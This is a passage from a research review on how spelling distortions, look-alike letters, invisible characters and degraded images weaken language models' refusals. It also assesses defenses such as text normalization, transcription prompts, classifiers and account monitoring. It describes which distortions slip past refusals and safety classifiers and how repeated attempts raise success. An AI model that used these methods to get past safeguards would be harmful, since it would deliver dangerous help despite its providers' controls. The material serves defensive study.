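where x is its activation just before the reply, r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. A distorted request gets through if its score falls below τ. Mismatched generalization would lower the score because safety training never connected that kind of input with refusal. Late recognition would leave too little time for the score to rise, and a disguised word would remove something that normally raises it. Random variation would push some scores below the threshold and others above it.

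Ifebi and colleagues found evidence of scores that stayed too low. Linear probes could distinguish harmful from harmless requests well in all but the languages with the least training data, even where the models often failed to refuse. The researchers infer that the models represented the harm but did not convert it into a refusal. However, a probe can pick up information that a model does not use. Each harmful request also differed from its harmless partner in its key words, so the probes may have learned to recognize topics instead of harm.

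Later work has shown that a single direction doesn't fully account for refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies groups of up to five independent directions, any combination of which controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities, and finds a different direction for each. Adding any of these directions to a model's activations raised refusals by a similar amount, though the style of refusal varied. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused 30% to 50% of some other kinds of request.

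Models also have backup features for refusal. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, broke the activations of two models into thousands of features and suppressed those that contributed to refusal. Some previously inactive features then became active and took over that role. A distortion that weakens one refusal signal may therefore leave others working, which could help explain why so few readable distortions cause failures in typed text.

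These studies also raise a problem for the late-recognition explanation, which requires harm to become detectable too late to affect refusal. Prakash and colleagues found the most effective refusal direction at layer 13 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. In a model like this, harm that became detectable somewhat later than usual could still affect refusal. Vision-language models may be arranged differently.

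### When everything becomes less reliable

A distortion might simply add random variation to the refusal score, so that some harmful requests fall below the refusal threshold and some harmless ones rise above it. If a model refuses almost every harmful request in plain text, almost any change in its responses to those requests will be toward compliance. A study that tests only harmful requests could therefore mistake general unreliability for a weakness in safety.

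The results for typed text mostly fit this explanation. In the study by David and colleagues, heavy typos affected harmless and harmful prompts about equally. Ordinary variation could account for many of the new failures in Maddula's study.

Reporting only the worst condition exaggerates the effect of random variation. Suppose a model gives harmful help with 5% of requests at each of nine levels of distortion, and a researcher tests 50 requests per level. The highest of the nine measured rates will average about 10%, even though the distortion has no effect.

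The problem is much smaller in a study as large as Song and colleagues'. If the true rate were 30% at all nine of their resolutions, choosing the highest result would overstate it by only two or three points, far too little to explain the peak for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random error also would not make compliance rise and fall at similar resolutions in several models.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B also suggest that the distortion did more than add noise. Look-alike characters raised its refusals of harmless requests from 11% to 30%. If the refusal scores follow a bell curve and the distortion only widened it, refusals of harmful requests should have fallen from 92% to about 73%, but they fell only to 91%. The distortion therefore seems to have made this model more cautious.

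*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compares skill and safety more directly. The researchers added between 2 and 64 unnecessary actions to each of 50 planning tasks for robots. On average across seven models, the share of workable plans fell by 15.0 percentage points and the share of safe plans fell by 18.6. General unreliability would produce roughly this pattern. But GPT-5-mini still made workable plans almost every time, while its safety score fell by 22.9 points.

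At least one model can therefore lose safety without losing skill. The reason is less clear. Avoiding danger may have been the harder part of the task, in which case overload would produce the same result. Unnecessary actions also add content to a task, whereas a distortion changes only its form.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Having a model transcribe a distorted request before answering should help under all four explanations, so an improvement would not show which one is right. The remedy Song and colleagues propose is even harder to interpret because they also instruct the model to assess the safety of the text. A test of the explanations would need to use transcription without that instruction and measure the effect on harmless requests too.

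Researchers can use training on distorted text to separate the explanations better if they train one copy of a model on harmless examples alone and another on a mix of harmful and harmless ones. Harmless examples give the model practice in reading distorted text, which should fix the failures if they come from late recognition or general unreliability. They would not fill a gap in safety training, because they contain nothing to refuse.

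The harmless control tasks should include some that sound alarming, such as the question about the Python process. A distortion that hides alarming words should reduce needless refusals of these requests, while general unreliability should increase them, at least for requests the model normally answers.

| Explanation | Harmless control tasks | Larger models | Training on distorted examples | Transcription before answering |
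|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization | Done about as well as in plain text | New failures as models learn to read more forms, unless safety training expands too | Harmful examples restore refusals, mainly for similar distortions; harmless examples alone do not | Restores refusals by putting the request in a familiar form |
| Late recognition | Done well if the model has time to read the text | Failures move to stronger distortions | Practice in reading helps, even with harmless examples alone | Restores refusals because the model finishes reading before it answers |
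| Reliance on surface cues | Fewer needless refusals when the distortion hides alarming words | Fewer failures if larger models rely more on meaning | A mixture helps; harmful examples alone teach the model to refuse unusual text | Restores refusals, including needless ones |
| General unreliability | More mistakes and more needless refusals | Fewer failures of every kind | Harmless examples improve all behavior | Improves all behavior if the transcription is accurate |

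## Making safety behavior hold across distortions

A developer can clean up a distorted request before the model reads it, have the model copy it out before answering, or train the model on distorted examples. They can also teach the model to reason from a written policy, or add a separate classifier that checks requests and answers for harm. Each remedy assumes a different cause of failure. Much of the evidence comes from spam filters and detectors of AI-written text, not from chat models that refuse requests.

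### Cleaning up the text

Input normalization rewrites a message in standard characters before the model reads it. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes rules for some of this. According to *Data interference* (2025), the rules cover two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters should always look the same, such as é stored as one character and é stored as an e followed by an accent. Compatibility equivalents share a meaning but can look different, like the full-width ｐ and the ordinary p. Neither kind covers look-alikes such as the Latin o and the Cyrillic о. *Stringalign* (2026) notes that a program needs a separate table to merge such characters.

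*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a full cleaning sequence for a detector of AI-written text. The table below applies its main steps to the sentence about the boy, then adds two steps the detector does not use, one for digits and one for spelling. The "o" in "boy" starts out as a Cyrillic letter, and the dot in "solve" stands for an invisible character.

| Step | Sentence after the step |
|---|---|
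| Distorted message | The bоy could not so·lve the ｐｒｏｂｌｅｍ so hé aksed f0r help. |
| Replace look-alikes from a table | The boy could not so·lve the problem so hé aksed f0r help. |
| Remove accents | The boy could not so·lve the problem so he aksed f0r help. |
| Remove invisible characters | The boy could not solve the problem so he aksed f0r help. |
| Replace digits inside words | The boy could not solve the problem so he aksed for help. |
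| Correct spelling | The boy could not solve the problem so he asked for help. |

Cleaning works very well on invisible characters. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), it restored 97% of documents exactly. The rest differed only because the cleaning also standardized some characters from the original text. Invisible characters had caused one detector to label 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written, and cleaning reduced this to 1.0%. Look-alike letters are harder to clean, but detection of texts containing them mostly returned to its normal level after cleaning. Cleaning requires negligible computation.

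Every step can also damage harmless text:

| Step | Harmless text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace look-alikes | Russian сор ("litter") | cop |
| Remove accents | German schön ("beautiful") | schon ("already") |
| Replace compatibility equivalents | 10² | 102 |
| Remove invisible characters | One emoji of a woman doctor | Two emoji, a woman and a medical symbol |
| Collapse repeated spaces | Python code, which depends on indentation | Code that no longer runs |
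| Replace digits | Room 101 | Room lol |
| Correct spelling | Dr Smyth | Dr Smith |

A program can leave the Russian word сор unchanged if it replaces look-alike letters only in words that mix alphabets. But someone could also spell the English word "cop" entirely in Cyrillic letters, which would produce the same characters as сор, so only the surrounding text would show which word the writer meant.

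A longer table of look-alike characters catches more distortions but causes more errors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Unicode's full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, and a shorter, hand-picked table removed 61.8%. The full list made four of nine detectors wrongly flag more human writers, while the shorter table did this to none. Unicode's list is meant for checking whether two names look alike, not for rewriting text. For example, it maps m to rn, which turns "problem" into "problern".

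Operators can limit the damage by cleaning a copy of the message, running the safety check on the copy and letting the model answer the original. Systems can also read the shapes of letters instead of their codes. *Pixel-KWS* (2026), a system that finds typed keywords in recorded speech, works from a picture of each keyword. When tested on look-alikes that were absent from its training data, it made fewer errors than a character-based version at every level of distortion. The character-based version's error rate rose by 25 to 31 percentage points. Reading shapes makes a table of look-alikes unnecessary, but it can't show whether сор is Russian or English.

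### Copying out the text before answering

For degraded pictures, Song and colleagues propose a single prompt with three steps. The model transcribes the text exactly, including any typos, then judges whether the text or its final question is harmful, and refuses if so. They describe the process as

P(R, S, T | I) = P(T | I) × P(S | T) × P(R | S, T),

where I is the picture, T the transcription, S the safety judgment and R the response. In this formula the judgment depends only on the clean transcription, the form in which they expect safety training to work best.

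The prompt reduced Qwen3-VL's harmful compliance from about 67% to 4% at the resolution where the model had complied most often. In a separate test of clear pictures with unusual typography, Doubao's rate fell from 3.8% to 1.0%.

Transcription may explain only part of the effect, because the prompt also tells the model to check for harm. In the comparison condition, the researchers told the models to answer the question in the picture and do nothing else. The researchers did not test the safety check without transcription. The formula is also idealized, because the model still receives the picture at every step and nothing forces it to judge the transcription alone. A stricter version would send only the transcription to a second copy of the model. Even then, if the first copy misread the word that made a request harmful, the second would judge a different request.

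The prompt increased the average output length by 102%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the prompt impractical for services that need fast replies or handle many requests.

Song and colleagues also tested three models on 300 harmless pictures of documents. None of the models refused, and their answers improved. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely an answer matches the expected text, Qwen3-VL rose from 0.39 to 0.55 and GPT-4.1 from 0.21 to 0.36. With no refusals in 300 pictures, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 1%. They do not describe the documents as degraded or alarming, so a better test would use blurred pictures of harmless questions that sound alarming.

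### Training on distorted examples

A model trained on distorted examples might learn to handle only the distortions it was shown, or it might learn to respond to the meaning of a message whatever its form. To find out which, researchers have to test it on distortions they left out of training.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) did this with spam text messages in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. They trained BERT to recognize spam, then retrained it with distorted copies of a tenth of the training spam. They used nine kinds of distortion for one version and only two, inserted characters and invisible characters, for another. The table shows how much of the spam each version caught in a separate set of 300 messages.

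| Distortion | No distorted training | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted characters | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Added spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted characters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped characters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Hidden reordering | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

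Salman and colleagues conclude that training carries over almost perfectly to similar distortions but leaves a large gap, 19.8 percentage points, for look-alike letters. However, the original model already caught at least 94% of spam with visible changes, so training had little room to improve detection there. Training on two other distortions nearly doubled detection of look-alike letters, the largest improvement on an unseen distortion. This was about two-thirds of the gain from training on look-alikes directly.

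But BERT may have learned to treat unusual characters as a sign of spam, rather than to read look-alikes better, because the researchers added distorted spam to the training data but no distorted legitimate messages. They also tested distortions only on spam, so their results can't rule this out. After training on all nine distortions, BERT wrongly flagged 0.82% of ordinary legitimate messages, up from 0.30%. A chat model that learned the same shortcut would refuse anything written in an unusual way.

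Cleaning up the training data can undo this kind of training. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalizing the training text removed the distorted examples the detector learned from, and therefore normalized only the messages the detector received in use.

David and colleagues tested a linear probe that detects malicious prompts from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious ones, but only 85.4% when they contained about three typing errors. Retraining the probe on random mixtures of similar errors raised the lower figure to 93.8%. It rose to 98.7% when the researchers instead added about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message and had the probe read the activations there, where the effect of the typos has mostly faded.

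Unfamiliar prompts were a much bigger problem than typos. On prompt collections left out of training, the probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts with no typos, and the added text raised this to 47.2%. Training on distorted copies of familiar requests would not close this gap.

Retraining must also continue as new distortions appear, just as the CAPTCHA solver relearned altered pictures every month. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early experiments at Anthropic, training a model on successful attacks did not generalize reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. This led the researchers to try separate classifiers.

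### Reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for training models to reason about a written safety policy before they answer. Developers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. They give it the relevant policy with each prompt and collect answers whose reasoning refers to that policy. They then train the model on these answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that can see the policy.

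In one example from the announcement, a user wrote a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. OpenAI's o1 decoded it in its reasoning, recognized that the user wanted help hiding payments from the police, and refused. Decoding the request gave o1 a plain version to which it could apply the policy, much as transcribing the text in a picture does.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests, but the announcement gives no rates for ciphers, misspellings or text in pictures. ROT13 is a cipher, so the reversed test doesn't cover it either.

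Later research supports the general approach. *Safety reasoning with guidelines* finds that training models simply to refuse makes them rely on superficial shortcuts. Models that reasoned from written guidelines did better on kinds of attack not in their training. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues taught models this kind of reasoning with only 1,000 examples. Safety improved by an average of 40%, while reasoning ability fell by an average of 1.1%. The safety tests were general, so these results do not show how much the method helps with distorted text.

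The language of the reasoning used in safety training may also affect how well the training generalizes. In a small experiment in BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, safety training carried over less well to other languages when the reasoning was in English than when it was translated. Training may carry over more easily to distorted English, because a model can read a misspelled request and still reason about it in ordinary English.

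OpenAI trained o3 to refuse harmful requests but later rewarded GPT-5 Thinking for giving safe answers, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). This change could help with distorted requests, because a harmful answer is often in plain text even when the request is not.

### Checking requests and answers with classifiers

A classifier outside the model can check the answer as well as the request. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. A language model wrote requests and answers on these subjects, and the researchers varied them by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks. They trained an input classifier on the requests and an output classifier on the answers. The output classifier updates its estimate of harm after every token and can stop an answer partway through.

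The researchers tested the system on attempts to get information about chemical weapons, including 5,681 that used methods or text changes absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them.

The test set excluded any attempt that failed on a version of the model without safety training. This usefully removes requests the model could not understand well enough to answer harmfully. But the researchers combined ciphers, translations and other methods in one overall rate, so the result does not show how well the classifiers handle look-alike letters or typos.

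An early prototype of the classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved version refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the rate of wrongful refusals depends on how many subjects the classifiers cover.

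*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the earlier design with three successors. In the last, a linear probe inside the model checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier. The system then combines their scores. Human testers tried to find serious weaknesses in all four designs.

| Design | Computing cost, compared with the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
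|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest design improves on the original classifiers mainly by using less compute. If the original classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, the newest design would add less than 1%. It also refuses about a third less traffic, 0.05% compared with 0.073% for the earlier design as rebuilt by Cunningham and colleagues. The reduction looks sevenfold when they compare the new rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The evidence for better protection is weak. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000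 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

The newest design relies on a probe, and typos might mislead it as they misled the probe that David and colleagues tested. That probe read the activations at a single token, whereas Anthropic's averages its scores over many tokens, which should make it more robust. When David and colleagues averaged over the last 16 tokens, a few typos lowered detection by only 0.9 percentage points, and typos in every second word lowered it by 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a comparable test, but they found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

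### Who bears the errors

David and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which more than 40% of real messages to language models contained typos or grammatical errors. In their own tests, typing errors mostly caused the probe to miss malicious prompts rather than flag harmless ones. This is reassuring for people who make spelling mistakes, but the researchers added the errors automatically and did not compare groups of writers.

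Random typos may not resemble the mistakes made by second-language writers and people with dyslexia, who may choose an unusual word, spell a word by its sound or repeat an error throughout a message. None of the studies of remedies described here reports refusal rates for either group. Spelling correction could help by putting their messages into a more familiar form, but it could also replace a correct name or an unusual word with the wrong one.

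There is more evidence that harmless text in unusual scripts can be refused or flagged. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of harmless requests written in look-alike letters and introduced as encoded text. People can also mix scripts by accident. The Russian keyboard layout puts the Cyrillic с on the same key as the Latin c, so a bilingual typist can switch alphabets without noticing. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, tested a scanner for malicious instructions, which flagged harmless policy text in Hebrew, code that mentioned payments and numbered tutorials. There were only two cases of each, too few to estimate a rate.

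An average refusal rate can hide large differences between groups. If a classifier refuses 0.05% of all messages, and all the refused messages come from a group that sends 1% of the total, then it refuses 5% of that group's messages.

False alarms also make up a larger share of refusals when harmful messages are rare. Salman and colleagues calculate the share of flagged messages that really are spam as

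PPV = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)),

where π is the share of all messages that are spam, TPR is the share of spam that the classifier catches, and FPR is the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly flags. For their retrained BERT model, these rates are 98.66% and 0.82%. If 5% of messages are spam, 86% of the flagged messages really are spam. If a classifier with the same error rates looked for harmful requests that made up one message in a thousand, only 11% of the messages it flagged would be harmful. The other 89% would come from people who had asked for nothing wrong.

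Developers could directly measure how much more often a model refuses harmless requests because of how each group writes. Second-language writers, people with dyslexia and users of mixed scripts would write harmless requests, including some on sensitive subjects such as medicine and chemistry. An editor would correct the spelling and characters without changing the meaning, and the model would respond to both versions. For each group, the difference in refusal rates would show the effect of the original spelling and characters. About 800 pairs per group should be enough to detect a rise in refusals from 1% to 3%.

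## What the CAPTCHA contest suggests about distorted inputs

By 2013, a program could read the hardest distorted words that Google showed its visitors, and many people could not. Better reading helped the attacker in that contest, but it is less clear which side it helps when someone sends a distorted request to a model, because the attacker then chooses the distortion and the model has to read it. Distorted requests may therefore remain a problem even when models read well.

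### Who chooses the distortion

A website that uses a CAPTCHA chooses a distortion to defend itself, and an attacker needs a program that can read the distorted text. When an attacker sends a distorted request to a model, the attacker chooses the distortion, and the developer's model has to read the request and then judge whether to help.

| | CAPTCHA | Distorted request |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the distortion | Website (defender) | User (attacker) |
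| Has to read it | Attacker's program | Defended model |
| If the machine can't read it | The website stays protected | The user gets no harmful help, but harmless requests fail too |
| If the machine can read it | The attacker gets in | The outcome depends on the model's judgment |
| Why people must be able to read it | Visitors have to pass | Evaluators need to know that the meaning is unchanged |

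The attacker moves second in both contests. A website picks a distortion T, and attackers respond with the best program A they can build. A developer trains a model M, and users respond with whatever distortion works best against it. The two defenders are therefore trying to achieve

CAPTCHA: min over T of max over A of P(A reads T)

Distorted request: min over M of max over T of P(M gives harmful help with T).

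Distorting a request takes an attacker much less effort than breaking a CAPTCHA. Chellapilla and Simard labeled 2,500 puzzles by hand for each scheme they attacked, whereas a user can try a new spelling in seconds. A developer also has to prepare for every distortion a user might try, while a website needs only one that programs can't read. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that training against a fixed set of altered inputs quickly fails once attackers adapt.

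Developers can retrain a model on a distortion it handles badly, but the improvement may not extend to other kinds of altered text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter for harmful requests that the researchers tested on Russian text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The filter had been trained on almost the same distortion, with different substitutes for a few letters, yet it missed 67.5% of the harmful requests. After the researchers matched the training examples to the test and made other changes, it missed 12.5%. It still missed 30.7% of harmful requests rewritten in an informal style, which its training had not covered.

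A website can distort a word only as far as people can still read it, which is why CAPTCHA designers needed a "sweet spot". An attacker who needs only the model to understand a message doesn't have this limit, but the reversed test does because it counts only messages that people can read. As models improve, the test can expand only to distortions that people can read but models can't yet, such as the full-size DecoyBench pictures that İncidelen and colleagues tested. Misuse has more room to grow because models may also learn to read ciphers that people can't.

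If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. The one-in-10,000 target for CAPTCHAs came from comparing this cost with what a person would charge to solve the puzzle. That comparison makes sense for a spammer, who has to solve a new puzzle for every account, but not for harmful requests, because a user needs a dangerous answer only once and can then copy it freely. Failed attempts are riskier for that user, though, because the provider can learn from a refused request what the user wants, whereas a wrong CAPTCHA answer looks like an ordinary visitor's mistake.

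### What repeated attempts do

A model that almost always refuses can still fail when someone keeps trying. Let p be the probability that one attempt gets harmful help. The probability that all k attempts fail to get it is (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one safety failure in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
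| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk of a failure at about 1% over 100 attempts, a developer needs a failure rate of 0.01% per attempt. The old CAPTCHA target was also 0.01%, but it was based on prices.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Some of the best public figures for checking it come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent processes, such as an email. These figures show how far the formula's predictions can be from the observed success rates, but they don't show how models handle unusual spelling, because the attacks are not distorted requests.

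The results in the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and three of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026. None of these tests used Anthropic's extra filters for prompt injection.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success | Formula |
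|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.7% | 200 | 17.5% | 75% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) | 66% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios (78%) | nearly 100% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, and the Opus 5 result shows why. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. The success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average of 0.54% doesn't match the rate in any scenario.

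When failure rates differ between requests, the formula always overestimates the average chance of failure over repeated attempts. Suppose one request has a 2% failure rate per attempt and another never fails. Using the average rate of 1%, the formula predicts a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts. The actual chance is 87% for the first request and zero for the second, which averages to 43%.

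Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain a 2024 finding that repeated random variation raises the average chance of a failure in a regular way. If F(k) is the average share of requests that have produced at least one failure after k attempts, then approximately

−log F(k) = a × k^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model and the type of input. Each request on its own still follows 1 − (1 − p)^k, but a minority with very small p slow the average down. For example, if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share without a failure is 1/(k + 1). After 99 attempts, 1% of requests still have not failed. If every request had p = 0.5, practically none would be left.

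An evaluator therefore needs to know how failure rates vary between requests, as well as their average. The same applies when evaluating safeguards. When Anthropic added a filter for injected instructions to Opus 5 in its coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded fell sevenfold, from 2.68% to 0.39%. But out of 40 scenarios, the number in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded fell only from 27 to 11. The filter protected much less against a persistent attacker than the rate per attempt suggests.

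Attempts also affect one another. An attacker who learns from refusals can make later attempts more likely to succeed, so the formula may underestimate the risk. Zhou and colleagues found that repeating the same words to a model with its randomness turned down may add almost nothing to the chance of success. A provider may also notice the attempts and close the account.

### Two forecasts

One forecast is that safety failures will grow as models learn to read more distortions, wherever safety training lags behind. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) states, "A more capable model is not automatically a more constrained model." The other is that a model that recovers a message's meaning well will apply its safety rules to that meaning, closing the gap in safety between distorted and plain text.

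The rate of harmful compliance with distorted requests is r × h, where r is the share of those requests that a model can read and h is the share of the readable ones that it complies with harmfully. The forecasts disagree about h. Suppose r rises from 40% to 95% in the next model generation. If h stays at 10%, harmful compliance rises from 4% to 9.5%. If h drops to 2%, it falls to 1.9%.

If failures grow with reading ability, each generation of models should fail most on the kinds of text it has just learned to read, until developers extend its safety training to cover them. If the gap closes, h should approach its plain-text level even for distortions that safety training didn't include, though a model might still fail for a while on text it can barely read.

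The clearest evidence that safety failures grow as models become more capable comes from encodings, which people can't read. GPT-4 gave harmful help with Base64 requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow, and *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) reports that larger Llama 3.1 models were less safe than smaller ones when requests were encoded. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that disguising questions lowered a weaker Claude model's benchmark accuracy by 33.1% but the strongest model's by only 7.7%. These results show that stronger models can do more with a disguised request, but not that they refuse fewer.

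Models may also understand a harmful request without refusing it. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) rewrote harmful requests in unfamiliar literary and rhetorical styles. Attacks on leading models succeeded 51.3 percentage points more often with the rewritten requests than with the originals. This gap is larger than we would expect if safety rules followed a request's meaning. However, changing a request's words and framing may affect a model differently from changing its spelling.

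Some comparisons support the forecast that the gap will close. Of the five models Maddula tested, Gemma 2 9B misread the fewest prompts (2.9%) and gave the most safe responses (93.2%). Llama 3.1 8B misread half as many prompts as the smaller Llama 3.2 3B and gave harmful help about a third as often (0.5% compared with 1.4%). But Gemma 3 4B misread more prompts than Gemma 2 9B and gave harmful help slightly less often. All five models are small, and they differ in their safety training as well as their reading ability.

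Song and colleagues' results fit both forecasts at different stages, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed most often on partly legible pictures. Larger models did not consistently do better or worse. At each model's worst resolution, the largest Qwen3-VL model had a lower rate of harmful compliance (67.4%) than a smaller one (86.2%), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar rates.

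Few studies directly compare successive model generations. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 harmful prompts to two generations of four model families. Half the prompts were text only, and half combined text and pictures. People judged the responses, and the table shows how often they were harmful.

| Older model → newer model | Text only | With a picture |
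|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

For GPT and Claude, failures with pictures rose to about the level for text, nearly closing the gap between them. This is closer to the forecast of growing failures, although better reading may not be the cause. Only 89 of the 363 picture prompts had harmful text inside the image, and the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often in general. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the older models. For GPT-4o with text-only prompts, the main text gives 4.3% and the table gives 30%. Both sets show overall failure rates rising for GPT and Claude.

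Progress may not be steady. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to find attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable in all three runs of the search, and only 1.4% to 7.9% of attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another. A new model might therefore resist an old collection of distorted prompts but fail on ones nobody has collected yet.

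More safety training could eventually shift the advantage from attackers to defenders. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares how much attackers and defenders of text classifiers gain from more computing power. When both sides doubled their computing power, attackers gained more at every model size tested, but the trend suggested that defenders might gain more than attackers with much larger models trained on attacks. The study does not test whether chat models refuse distorted requests.

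Neither forecast has strong support yet for distortions that people can read. Evaluators could test both if a future model can read DecoyBench's shaded text. They could compare the model's refusals of shaded and plain requests before its developer adds such pictures to safety training, then repeat the comparison with its successors.

### Where the either-way argument fails

The 2003 argument that a CAPTCHA is useful even when broken depended on a proven link between passing the test and solving a hard AI problem. No such link exists between reading a distorted request and responding to it safely. After a model learns to read leetspeak, its developer still has to find out whether it refuses harmful requests written that way.

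Neither outcome of the reversed test is automatically beneficial. If a distortion gets the model to comply with a harmful request, the test has exposed a problem but not solved it. If the model can't read the distortion, it gives no harmful help, but it also can't help people who write that way for harmless reasons. Even a model that reads and safely handles every distortion in a test may fail on a new one.

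### Safeguards that do not depend on the form of a request

Once programs could read distorted words, websites began to rely on other evidence about their visitors. The checkbox version of reCAPTCHA uses typing speed, cookies, device history and IP address, according to IBM's *What is CAPTCHA?*. Live Science reports that several newer services show no puzzle. They check, for example, whether a visit comes from a genuine device and how many automated requests have come from the same address.

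In *Let The Right One In*, Whalen, Meunier and colleagues (2022) proposed using a cryptographic proof from a visitor's device as evidence that the visitor is human. Cloudflare's *Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood* describes a version in which visitors use a hardware key, a small physical security device, instead of solving a CAPTCHA.

These signals can work even when the puzzle offers no protection. Andreas Plesner, whose team's model solved all of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles in 2024, told Live Science that the team changed its IP address for every test. If one address solved many puzzles, reCAPTCHA would give it harder ones or block it. But programs can also imitate human behavior. Ng Chong of United Nations University built a tool that browses like a person and sometimes avoids the picture puzzle. *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes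 a prediction that AI agents will probably become indistinguishable from people.

AI companies can also use safeguards that depend less on how someone writes a request:

| Safeguard | What it uses | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | The model's answer | The answer may be disguised, or harmful only in context |
| Action check | What an agent is about to do | The action may look routine |
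| Limited permissions | What the agent can access | The agent may misuse access it needs for its work |
| Account monitoring | A user's requests over time | The user may spread attempts over many accounts |
| Identity check | Who the user is | A verified person can still ask for something harmful |

Checks on an agent's actions are among the more promising defenses. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that hidden instructions succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 when it used a web browser without extra safeguards. With a filter on incoming material and a classifier that could block dangerous actions, one of about 1,290 attempts succeeded. The figures don't show how much each safeguard contributed.

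Two layers of defense work best when they fail on different attacks. If each layer misses 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% get past both, but if the same unusual spelling gets past both layers, the figure could be as high as 5%. An input filter and a check on the answer or action are less likely to fail together because the distortion may affect only the input.

Account monitoring works against repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account closed. With unlimited attempts, the user would almost certainly succeed eventually. With monitoring, the chance of succeeding before the account closes is

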